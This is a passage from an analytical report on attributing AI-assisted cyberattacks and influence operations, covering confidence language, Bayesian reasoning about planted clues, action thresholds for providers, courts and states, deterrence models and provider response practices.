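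ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This is a good rule, because someone who reads "we have high confidence that the group probably did it" may remember only "high". The two measures are still related, since evidence that supports only low confidence can seldom justify "almost certain".

### How AI companies word their findings

OpenAI mostly states likelihood and Anthropic mostly states confidence, so their readers often get only one of the two.

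In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI said parts of the campaign "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and other parts "likely" in Argentina and Kazakhstan. On the US scale, "very likely" means 80–95% and "likely" means 55–80%, but OpenAI did not say it was using that scale. It may have had more evidence for the first three countries. Facebook listed those three as the locations of the people managing the campaign's fake news pages, though OpenAI did not give this as its reason for the stronger wording.

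OpenAI's June report on Chinese operations also uses "likely" without defining it. An X account in the campaign against US tariffs had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI said this was not enough to connect the two operations conclusively, but added that the overlap "reinforces the impression of a nexus", suggesting a connection without saying how likely one is.

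Anthropic's September 2026 report uses low, medium and high confidence levels without defining them. Readers can also misread which claim a level applies to. In one case, somebody in China used Claude to try to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic had low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. State security would be behind the work either way, but a hurried reader could think the low rating meant that Anthropic doubted China's involvement.

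"High confidence" can be just as unclear when the claim is vague. Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood "with high confidence to UAE government officials", which could mean that officials ordered the work, paid for it or merely received it. The operator's instruction file named senior officials as the intended recipients, but a freelancer hoping for a government client might have written the same thing. Anthropic's heading makes the stronger claim that the operation was "UAE-directed". The evidence of government direction is better in an Iranian surveillance case, where Anthropic found that the operators had responded to tasks from senior officials.

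"Consistent with" is the weakest of these phrases, because the same evidence may be consistent with several rival conclusions.

Some security organisations publish definitions of their confidence levels. In *Confidence assessment*, the security company Sophos adapts ODNI's language and requires consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources for high confidence, with few assumptions and little potential for deception. In *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, also requires multiple sources, most or all of them trustworthy and with little or no conflict between them. By either definition, an AI provider that relied only on its own telemetry would struggle to justify high confidence about who sponsored an attack, however good the telemetry was. Both organisations also warn that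 a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. People easily forget this, as some did when they repeated Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 to China as fact.

A writer can avoid much of this by giving the reason along with the rating. In *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments*, Lee gives the example of a company that finds an attacker's malware on one of its systems. The company says it has low confidence that it was a target, and that it bases this judgment on the presence of the malware. Readers can then see that the company might have been a random victim.

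### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Investigators who start with a favourite suspect tend to notice evidence that fits that suspect. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and all the important evidence, then judges how well each item fits each explanation. Items that fit every explanation equally well do not help to choose between them. The analyst provisionally prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, and checks whether that choice depends on one or two items that could be wrong.

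One of OpenAI's cases from February 2026 shows how this works. A small group of ChatGPT accounts drafted emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm, that invited US state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. An analyst might fill in the table like this:

| Evidence | Recruitment by an intelligence service | Genuine consultancy | Fraud for money |
|---|---|---|---|
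| Prompts in Simplified Chinese during mainland business hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Offers of well-paid, vaguely described work | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Questions about where US federal offices and staff are | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Request for help with live face-swapping software | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |

The first two rows don't help distinguish between the explanations. The working hours don't even distinguish Hong Kong from the mainland, because both are in the same time zone. Recruitment is the best-supported explanation, but only because of the last two rows, neither of which is strong evidence. A fraudster might also want a list of places with many federal employees to write to. OpenAI concluded only that the accounts' behaviour indicated a possible intention to recruit, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

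Experiments have found little evidence that the method improves accuracy. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced people's bias towards their first idea, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it on working intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues without the training. In a related paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that the trained analysts had skipped some of its steps.

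Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the estimates of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The study had only 50 participants and used an invented problem, so the gain in a real investigation might be smaller. Still, it takes little effort to have several people write down their estimates separately before they discuss the case. The table is worth keeping too, because outsiders can see from it which rival explanations the investigators considered and why they rejected them.

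### How much one clue is worth

The table treats a poor fit as a poor fit, whether it is slightly awkward or nearly impossible. Bayes' rule takes the difference into account. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (how often the suspect leaves the clue ÷ how often others leave it)

Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a group carried out an attack. They then find a clue, such as an unusual way of naming files, that appears in 80% of that group's attacks and 2% of everyone else's. The clue is 40 times as common in the group's attacks (80 ÷ 2), so the odds become 40 to 9, which is a probability of 40/49, or about 82%.

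Now suppose that other attackers plant the clue in a further 5% of their attacks. It then appears in 7% of other people's attacks instead of 2%, and the probability is much lower. If they plant it in a further 20%, the clue actually leaves the group an unlikely suspect:

| Others' attacks with a planted clue | Others' attacks with the clue | How much commoner the clue is in the group's attacks | Probability that the group did it | US term |
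|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40 times | About 82% | Very likely |
| 5% | 7% | About 11 times | About 56% | Likely |
| 20% | 22% | About 3.6 times | About 29% | Unlikely |

The group behaves the same way in all three rows. The clue loses its value because more people outside the group also leave it.

AI could cause such a shift by making imitation easier. Whoever built Olympic Destroyer had to copy a North Korean program's header by hand, and got it wrong. Copying a person's writing now takes much less work. Anthropic found that people connected with an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts in his style. They did this to deceive the contacts, but a forger could use the same technique to frame somebody for an attack. Public attack frameworks have a similar effect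 even when nobody intends to deceive, because everyone who uses one leaves some of the same traces.

AI can also make a clue rarer in the real culprit's own attacks. If the group has a model rewrite its tools and the clue survives in only 40% of its attacks, finding it raises the probability to about 69% instead of 82%, even if nobody plants it. Planting weakens the attribution more in this example because the clue originally appeared in only 2% of other attacks, and five more appearances per hundred attacks more than triple that rate.

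Nobody knows how often evidence is planted, since a successful forgery goes into the records as the wrong group's work. An analyst who thinks the rate could be between 0% and 20% should report a range from about 29% to 82%. Such a wide range is a good reason for low confidence. The analyst can narrow it by looking for clues that a forger could not have known about, such as an unpublished server setting.

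The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 30% instead of 10%, the same clue would give about 94% with no planting and about 61% with planting in a further 20% of cases. Investigators should therefore say where their prior came from, for example from the number of groups known to attack that kind of victim. They should not base the prior on the clue itself, because that would count the clue twice.

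### A figure for each question

An investigator can be almost sure which model an attacker used but have little idea who paid for the attack. A single rating of "high confidence" for the whole attribution hides that difference.

Suppose a recovered prompt has settled that the attacker used AI. The investigators are 95% sure which model it was. If they are right about the model, there is a 90% chance that they have the right account. If they are right about both, there is an 80% chance that they have the right group, and if they are right about all three, a 70% chance that they have the right sponsor. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that everything up to that point is correct:

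| Question | Probability if the earlier answers are right | Probability that all answers so far are right | US term for the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | 95% | 95% | Almost certain |
| Which account? | 90% | About 86% | Very likely |
| Which group? | 80% | About 68% | Likely |
| Which sponsor? | 70% | About 48% | Roughly even chance |

No single step looks weak, but the full account is slightly more likely to contain an error than to be entirely correct. Investigators who call a certain ministry the "likely" sponsor on the basis of the 70% figure should add that this assumes they have identified the right group.

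The 48% is the probability that every part of the attribution is correct, but the ministry could be the sponsor even if another part is wrong. There is about a 32% chance that the investigators have the model, account or group wrong. If the ministry would still be the sponsor in a fifth of those cases, the probability that it sponsored the attack rises to about 54%. Separate evidence about the sponsor, such as an invoice, could raise that probability much further, even if nobody knew which model the attacker used.

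Investigators can state their confidence in each finding separately, as Anthropic did in its account of a Russian drone project. The developers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic judged that they were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not a state body. The developers claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two other state funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. A reader can accept the description of the team and leave the question of funding open.

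### When several reports rest on one source

Investigators can also become too sure by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the prior is again 10%, and a security company publishes a report that would be six times as likely to appear if the group were guilty than if it were innocent. The report raises the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 6:9, or a probability of 40%. Then a newspaper and a government committee repeat the finding. Someone who treats all three as independent multiplies the odds by six three times and gets 216:9, or a probability of 96%. But the newspaper and the committee have added no evidence, so the correct figure is still 40%.

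If the newspaper had also obtained a server log, the log would count only for the new evidence it added. A log three times as likely if the group were guilty as if it were innocent would raise the probability of guilt to about 67%.

Propagandists also exploit readers who mistake repetition for confirmation. Anthropic describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles that then appeared across a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets. Each story therefore looked as if several newsrooms had confirmed it.

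To judge whether two reports are independent, an investigator has to check what evidence each one started from. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform for, or on behalf of, the company S2T. Anthropic said its findings independently corroborated a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The journalists had worked from a company brochure in leaked Colombian military files, while Anthropic had observed someone building a similar product three years later. These sources are different, so their agreement adds some confidence. It would add less if Anthropic had relied on the brochure to connect the account to S2T, and Anthropic did not explain how it made that connection.

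A report with a single source may be correct, but it isn't enough for someone repeating it to claim high confidence. *Sherman Kent for CTI*, a guide for threat analysts by anpa1200, corrects an imaginary report that claims with high confidence that the attackers had a state sponsor, because one security company said so and the attackers' tools overlapped. The corrected version lists the sponsor as unknown, with low confidence, and names a criminal for hire, an independent hacktivist and a false flag as alternatives.

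### A model statement

ODNI expects analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and identify what would change their judgement. All of this fits on less than a page. The example below continues the case of the imaginary freight company whose customer database an intruder copied using a stolen API key. In the example, a warehouse company suffered a similar theft in March.

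- Claim: The same intruder stole data from the freight company and the warehouse company.
- Level: This links two incidents in one cluster. It does not name a person, and the sponsor, if there was one, is unknown.
- Likelihood: Very likely (80–95%).
- Confidence: Moderate. The AI provider has matched the freight company's log to its own telemetry, but nobody outside the warehouse company has checked the other log.
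- Evidence: The same rented server contacted both victims. Both logs contain the same long instruction file, including a misspelt command, and searches have found no public copy of it.
- Assumption: The warehouse company's log is complete and nobody has altered it.
- Rivals: Two intruders may have used the server one after the other, but the hosting company's records show a single unbroken rental. Someone may have copied the first intruder's file, but would have needed access to a private one.
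- What would change this judgement: A copy of the instruction file for sale on a criminal forum, or a sign that the server's renter had shared the password, would lower the likelihood. A match between the warehouse log and the provider's telemetry would raise confidence. A payment in the renter's real name could identify a suspect, which would need a separate statement.

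## How sure each responder must be before acting

How sure a responder has to be depends on what it plans to do. A provider that suspends the wrong API key can restore it the same day, but lifting sanctions on an innocent person after three years does not undo the harm already done. The responder has to compare the harm of acting against the wrong party with the harm of letting the attacker go.

### The threshold rule

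Let p be the probability that the suspect is responsible. Let W be the harm of acting against the wrong party and L the harm of sparing the right one, both in the same units. Acting does this harm only if the suspect is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × W. Holding back does harm only if the suspect is guilty, so its expected harm is p × L. Acting is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

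p > W / (W + L)

Suppose a provider sees a key sending what look like attack commands. Suspending the key for an afternoon would do 1 unit of harm to an innocent customer, while leaving it with an attacker would do 9 units of harm to other people. Suspension does less expected harm when the probability that an attacker has the key is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the provider is 20% sure that an attacker has it, the expected harm is 0.8 units from suspension and 1.8 from inaction. The provider should suspend the key even though the customer is probably innocent.

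Suppose a sanction that freezes a person's assets for years would do 9 units of harm to an innocent person, while sparing a guilty one would do only 1, because a hacker abroad may carry on even if sanctioned. The threshold for imposing the sanction is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, so a government that is 80% sure should not impose it.

L should include only the harm that the measure would prevent. If the attacker has spare keys and suspending this one would prevent only 3 of the 9 units of harm, L is 3 and the provider's threshold rises to 25%. W also varies from case to case. If a hospital's appointment system runs on the key, W might be 9, and the threshold would be 50% if L is also 9.

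Nobody can measure W and L precisely, and the responder often bears neither. A provider loses little if it cuts off a small customer by mistake or if an attacker robs a stranger. Writing down estimates of both helps because other people can then challenge them.

### Undoing a mistake and waiting for evidence

A measure that the responder can undo has a smaller W, provided somebody reviews it. A suspension does little harm if one phone call can end it, but it could ruin a small business if the appeal queue is three weeks long.

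Reversible measures also let a responder act in stages. The provider can suspend the key at 10% confidence, call the owner, and decide about a permanent ban when it knows more.

A responder that has passed the threshold should sometimes still wait. Suppose a ministry is 92% sure of its suspect for the sanction above. Acting now has an expected harm of 0.08 × 9, or 0.72. Police have just seized a server that will settle the question within a month, and a month's delay would do 0.1 units of harm if the suspect is guilty. Waiting therefore has an expected harm of about 0.09, so the ministry should wait. The provider with the 20% suspicion should instead act now if an attacker could do 5 units of harm in the day it takes to reach the key's owner. Waiting would then have an expected harm of 1, compared with 0.8 for suspending the key immediately.

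Low confidence is another reason to wait, since new evidence is then more likely to change the estimate. Sometimes, though, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. In the earlier example of a clue that forgers may have planted, the analyst could narrow the probability only to between 29% and 82%. That whole range is above the threshold for suspending the key and below the threshold for the sanction, so the analyst needs a better estimate only for measures whose threshold falls within it.

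### Measures that need no named culprit

Many useful measures depend on a fact about a key, an address or a payment. In these cases p is the probability of that fact, which is often far higher than the probability that any particular person is guilty.

Revoking a stolen key is the easiest case, because the provider doesn't need to identify the thief first. In the freight-company example, the dental-software firm would want the provider to cancel its key whoever had stolen it.

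Blocking an address requires only evidence that the attack comes from it. The risk is that the block also cuts off others who share the address. A company that blocks one rented server from its own network does little harm, but an internet provider that blocks a shared address for all its customers may do a lot.

A false alarm sent to likely victims does even less harm, since it mostly wastes their time. But fraudsters can send false warnings too, so a warning should give the recipient an independent way to check it.

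To recall a payment, a bank needs good reason to think the payer was deceived, but it doesn't need to know who was behind the fraud. Waiting makes the money harder to recover because it moves on so quickly. A temporary hold is safer than an immediate refund, because the payer may be lying and the recipient may be an honest seller.

Governments may also be able to get a server switched off without agreeing on who ordered the attack. A 2021 report by a UN group of government experts encourages a state under attack to notify the state from which the activity comes, which should then take reasonable steps to deal with it. The notice does not imply that the notified state was responsible, and a reply does not mean that it accepts the claim.

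### What courts and police require

Police and courts cannot choose their own thresholds. In the United States, the main standards, from lowest to highest, are:

- Reasonable suspicion: specific facts that would lead a reasonable officer to suspect a crime. This is enough for a brief stop and some questions.
- Probable cause: a fair probability, based on the facts, that a person committed a crime or that a search will find evidence. Police need this for an arrest or a search warrant.
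- Preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not. Most civil cases use this standard.
- Clear and convincing evidence: a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Courts use this in some civil cases with serious consequences.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt: the standard for a criminal conviction.

Other countries draw the lines elsewhere. British police, for example, can make an arrest on reasonable suspicion.

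Only "more likely than not" translates directly into a number. It means anything above 50%, which is the threshold when acting against an innocent party is as bad as failing to act against a guilty one. The Supreme Court has refused to express probable cause as a percentage, and courts do not put a figure on reasonable doubt either. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

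These standards apply to everything the law requires, not just the attacker's identity. A jury acquitted Steve Kramer over the fake Biden calls although he admitted arranging them.

The standard of proof for US sanctions is low. The Treasury Department decides whether a person or group meets the terms of a presidential order, such as the 2015 order on foreign cyberattacks. Anyone sanctioned can ask the Treasury to remove them from the list, or sue. If they sue, a court considers whether the decision was arbitrary and whether "substantial evidence" supports it. This means more than a scrap of evidence, but it can be less than would show that a claim is more likely true than not. The government may also show the judge classified evidence that the sanctioned person never sees.

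A sanction could therefore survive in court even if the judge thought the person was probably innocent. The 90% in the worked example is a proposed standard for officials to set themselves, and the law doesn't require it. An official might reply that sanctions deter other attackers, which makes L larger and the threshold lower. This is a fair point if sanctions do have that effect.

### When a group's acts count as the state's

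Holding a state responsible is harder, because the investigator has to prove a legal relationship as well as the facts. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of attribution. Technical attribution establishes where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a public declaration of who was responsible. Legal attribution treats an act as the state's own under international law, and a minister's accusation is not enough to establish it.

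The rules come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Most lawyers regard them as binding custom. An act counts as the state's in four main situations:

- An organ of the state, such as an army unit or intelligence agency, carried it out. A private team also counts if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy.
- National law gave a private body some governmental authority, and the body was using that authority.
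- A person or group acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own.

A state remains responsible when its officials exceed their orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official systems to shut down another country's power grid without permission. An official who breaks into computers purely for private gain acts as a private person, and the state is not responsible for the act itself.

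Most disputes concern hackers outside the government. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which in practice means control over the particular operation. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped choose their targets, but that even this did not make it responsible for their abuses. Another tribunal later proposed a looser test of "overall control", but the court rejected it in a case about the Bosnian genocide, according to Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found*. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential expert study of international law in cyberspace, applies the strict test to cyber operations.

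Paying for an attack may therefore not make a state legally responsible for it. A record of a ministry paying a hacking group would be strong evidence of who sponsored the attack, but a lawyer would still need evidence that the ministry ordered or controlled it. A state that knowingly lets criminals work from its territory may have breached a duty of its own, but that does not make their attacks acts of the state.

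Chen and colleagues warn that AI can hide the human decisions on which these rules depend. Even so, a state may still be responsible when its military unit launches an agent that goes beyond its task. If the state is responsible for an officer who exceeds orders, there is a good case that it should be responsible for the unit's software too. But this is an argument by analogy, because the lawyers who wrote the articles were thinking of people and organisations.

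### Countermeasures and the required proof

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but is lawful as a response to that state's breach. Its purpose must be to make the other state stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The injured state must normally first demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate. The measure must not involve force, must be in proportion to the injury, and must be reversible as far as possible. Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid, do not have to meet these conditions.

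A state that acts against the wrong target has itself broken the law. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought this was true even if the mistake was reasonable, according to *Attribution*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

The law of state responsibility sets no general standard of proof. Courts normally set their own, but few cyberattacks reach an international court. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a paper which argues that countermeasures in effect require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the law makes no allowance for mistakes. Self-defence, which can involve military force, requires only a reasonable belief. The paper proposes reversing the order, with a preponderance of the evidence for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence.

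The proposal fits the threshold rule, since a state can undo most countermeasures but cannot undo an air strike. The paper's description of the present law is less convincing, because it treats liability for mistakes as a standard of proof. Liability depends on whether the state was right, not on how sure it was, so a state that was 99% sure but wrong is still liable. The risk of liability gives a state more reason to avoid mistakes and should therefore raise the threshold, but it doesn't set the threshold at any particular level.

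Governments also disagree about how much evidence they must make public. The UN experts wrote that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and that an attack's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. That wording does not require states to publish their evidence, and CCDCOE lists eleven states that have said they have no duty to do so, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Australia has said it attributes attacks in its "sole discretion".

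Eichensehr (2020) argues that international law should require a public accusation to include enough evidence for others to cross-check it. Eichensehr accused the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands of blocking such standards. Governments have reason to resist, because evidence can expose a spy or a wiretap. But a duty to allow cross-checking would not require them to publish everything. A government could release the server addresses and withhold how it got them. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends the smaller step of stating the degree of confidence in the findings, which would reveal almost no secret information.

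The Chinese and European lawyers who together wrote the report by Chen and colleagues also disagreed. According to GCSP, the Geneva centre that published it, both sides wanted states to substantiate their accusations but differed on how strict the requirements should be, particularly for responses that a state takes on its own.

States can now discuss this in a permanent forum on cyberspace, which replaced a series of temporary groups, according to *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (Vihul, 2026). At the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the EU's delegate counted over 100 states that had published legal positions, alone or jointly. A group of 33 countries still listed state responsibility among the topics that need discussion, and the Pacific island states warned against moving too quickly towards new binding rules.

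### When attackers adapt

In the threshold rule, p is fixed when the responder makes a decision, but attackers watch how governments respond and adjust. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically. In the model, several possible attackers each know what they would gain from an attack. A defender gets an imperfect clue about whether anyone attacked and who it was, then decides whether to retaliate.

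The defender gains y, a value between 0 and 1, by retaliating against a party that did attack, and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent party. It therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt it assigns is above 1 − y, which is the threshold rule with W = 1 − y and L = y.

In the model, the attackers also affect one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. This is one reason to be careful with a prior based on a group's record. Baliga and colleagues find that aggressive and easily recognised attackers are the most attractive to imitate, which fits the Olympic Destroyer attackers' decision to imitate North Korea.

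Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In an invented example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers with equal opportunities to attack. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli then has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

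Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. The effects can be followed step by step:

1. If nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that looked Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi. Iran stops retaliating for such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia has nothing left to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so the chance that one is really Israeli falls to about 62%. Iran stops retaliating for these too.
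4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran now detects more attacks than before and deters nobody.

Stronger evidence can backfire in a different way. In a second example, the United States retaliates for some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, though any of them might be a false alarm. It then discovers that some of the attacks contain code that only North Korea uses. When the code is missing, the United States becomes less sure that there was an attack at all, so it retaliates less often. This raises the chance that North Korea attacks from 25% to 33%.

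Governments might similarly come to expect a matching log from an AI provider. An attack without one may then look too uncertain to punish, and attackers could exploit that by running open-weight models.

Baliga and colleagues chose their numbers to show that these effects are possible, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the effects are. They also found improvements that always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or detecting previously missed attacks whose source is clear. Better detection also helps when the newly detected attacks are no harder to attribute than those already being detected. AI could make that condition harder to meet if many attackers use similar tools or imitate each other, a possibility that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also raises.

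In the model, a defender also benefits from announcing a policy in advance. If it commits to retaliating after clear evidence, even when it would later prefer not to, it faces fewer attacks from every potential attacker. But the defender may do better to commit to less retaliation when the evidence is ambiguous.

One result goes against the advice to prefer mild, reversible measures. Giving a defender a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because the defender may use it where they would otherwise have used a stronger one. Governments therefore have a reason not to make a mild sanction the automatic response to every attack. This concern matters less for revoking a key or blocking an address, which stops an attack whether or not it deters anyone.

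Alliances have to decide together, which changes how often they make each kind of mistake. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares voting rules by the probabilities of "true" and "false" retaliation. Suppose three allies judge independently, and each votes to retaliate 80% of the time against a guilty state and 10% of the time against an innocent one. If all three must agree, they retaliate against the guilty state 51% of the time and the innocent one 0.1% of the time. With a majority vote, the figures are 90% and 3%. Unanimity, which the EU requires for sanctions, protects innocent states but lets many attackers escape retaliation. In practice, allies often share the same intelligence, so the second and third votes may add little information.

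### When blame is worth it

A victim who is certain of the attacker may still have good reason to stay silent. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model a victim who must decide whether to blame an attacker. Blame hurts some attackers and leaves others untouched. Let v be the probability that blame would hurt this one. The victim gains g from blaming an attacker it can hurt, pays C for blaming one it cannot, and pays n for staying silent. For a victim who is unsure, blame is worthwhile when:

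v > (C − n) / (g + C)

This has the same form as the threshold rule, with W = C − n and L = g + n, but v measures the attacker's vulnerability rather than its guilt. If C is 4, g is 2 and n is 1, the threshold is 50%. If public anger makes silence more damaging and raises n to 3, the threshold falls to about 17%, even though the evidence has not changed. The timing of a public accusation may therefore reflect political pressure more than new evidence.

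Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not at first blame Israel for bombing a nuclear facility. Syria probably knew who had done it but had no good way to respond, and an accusation without a response would have made it look weak. In 2016, by contrast, growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

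They also conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution, because an attacker whom blame cannot hurt will attack anyway. To deter attacks, the victim has to reduce the attacker's gains or increase its losses. This conclusion is too strong for most responders. The model has only one suspect, so an innocent party never suffers from a false accusation. It also makes blame the victim's only response, whereas a bank that identifies the right account can recover money even if blame would not hurt the thief.

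### Responders compared

The percentages in the table come from applying the threshold rule to assumed harms, with the ratio of W to L in brackets. Readers who disagree with a ratio can substitute their own. The legal entries describe US law, except in the last three rows, which cover international law and norms.

| Responder and measure | What it must establish | How sure it must be | Law or argument | How easily undone |
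|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone warns a likely victim | The victim is at risk | 5% (1:19) | Argument | Easily, with a correction |
| AI provider suspends a key | The key is carrying an attack | 10% (1:9) | Argument | Within minutes |
| Company blocks an address on its network | The attack comes from that address | 20% (1:4) | Argument | Within minutes |
| Bank holds a payment | Someone deceived the payer | 20% (1:4) | Argument, within banking law | Easily, though a delay can hurt |
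| Telephone carrier cuts off a caller | The caller's own line, not just the displayed number, carries the fraud | 20% (1:4) | Argument, within telephone law | Within hours |
| Platform removes a group of accounts | One deceptive operation runs them | 75% (3:1) | Argument | Accounts can return, but the audience may not |
| AI provider bans a customer for good | The customer, and not a thief, ran the attack | 75% (3:1) | Argument | On appeal |
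| Police arrest a person | The person committed a crime | Probable cause | Law | Release is quick, but the harm remains |
| Regulator or civil court orders a payment | The defendant broke the rule | Usually more likely than not | Law | By repayment |
| Criminal court convicts | The defendant committed every part of the crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | Law | On appeal, but not the time in prison |
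| Treasury imposes a lasting sanction | The target meets the terms of the order | Substantial evidence; 90% (9:1) | Law for the first, argument for the second | Slowly |
| Government publicly accuses a state | The state was behind the attack | Substantiated; 80% (4:1) | Non-binding norm for the first, argument for the second | A retraction rarely repairs the damage |
| Government takes countermeasures | The act was legally the state's and broke an obligation | No agreed standard, but liable if wrong | Law on liability; standard in dispute | Must be reversible as far as possible |
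| Government uses force in self-defence | The state was responsible for an armed attack | Reasonable belief; some propose clear and convincing evidence | Expert view of the law for the first, argument for the second | Not at all |

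## What developers, platforms and other companies can do

Companies can usually act before a court or government does, because they run the services attackers use and can stop serving customers who break their rules. An AI provider has the most options. It should save its evidence before doing anything else, and leave irreversible actions until last.

### A provider's response

The provider has to preserve its records first because it may otherwise delete them before an investigator asks for them. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, says that the company stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or not at all for approved customers who have switched off abuse monitoring. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify saving a copy, but the provider should copy only the records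 of the accounts involved and set a date for deleting the copy.

A provider can suspend an account without knowing who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned Korean-speaking users who were developing malware, although it could not independently establish whether they were North Korean. A single request to translate a text or fix some code may be innocent or part of an attack, so OpenAI looks for patterns across many prompts. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. A provider that suspended everyone who pasted in a scam message would therefore cut off many people who were trying to identify scams.

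Investigators may want to leave an attacker connected for a while to see who else is involved, but this is hard to justify during an intrusion. In one ShinyHunters case, Anthropic saw the attackers go from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

If the key was stolen, the provider should cancel it, leave the owner's other keys working unless they are also at risk, and tell the owner when and from where the thief used it. The provider should send this notice to a contact the owner registered before the theft, because an intruder may be reading the account's email.

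The logs may also identify other victims. Another ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A provider that finds such tokens in its logs can warn each organisation, and should also tell Microsoft, which runs the login system and may be able to cancel the tokens faster. Because the model's log may be wrong, a first notice should describe signs of an intrusion and give the victim something to check.

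The provider can then turn its findings into new detection rules. It should test them on past traffic to see how many innocent customers they would flag. Rules based on writing style may not last long, because attackers can change their punctuation more easily than how they operate. One scam network apparently removed the em dashes from its messages after people began to treat them as a sign of AI.

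After closing the accounts in its malware cases, OpenAI gave technical indicators to industry partners. Anthropic also shares intelligence with partners and authorities "where appropriate". A recipient may ban people based on this information, so the provider should include its reasons and level of confidence.

Publishing should come last and needs the strongest evidence, at least when the report identifies someone, because a correction seldom reaches everyone who read the accusation. Anthropic publishes its cases partly to help other developers recognise similar activity.

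### How a suspended customer can appeal

Microsoft's software flags harmful content and suspicious patterns of use, and an employee may then review the prompts. If the company confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Severe or repeated abuse can lead straight to suspension. OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals against bans through online forms.

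Customers can answer an accusation only if they know what it is. A provider can give the dates, the key and the kind of activity without revealing how it detected them. The imaginary dental-software firm from the freight-company case could then point to the public code that exposed its key, and show that the requests did not come from its own servers. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal.

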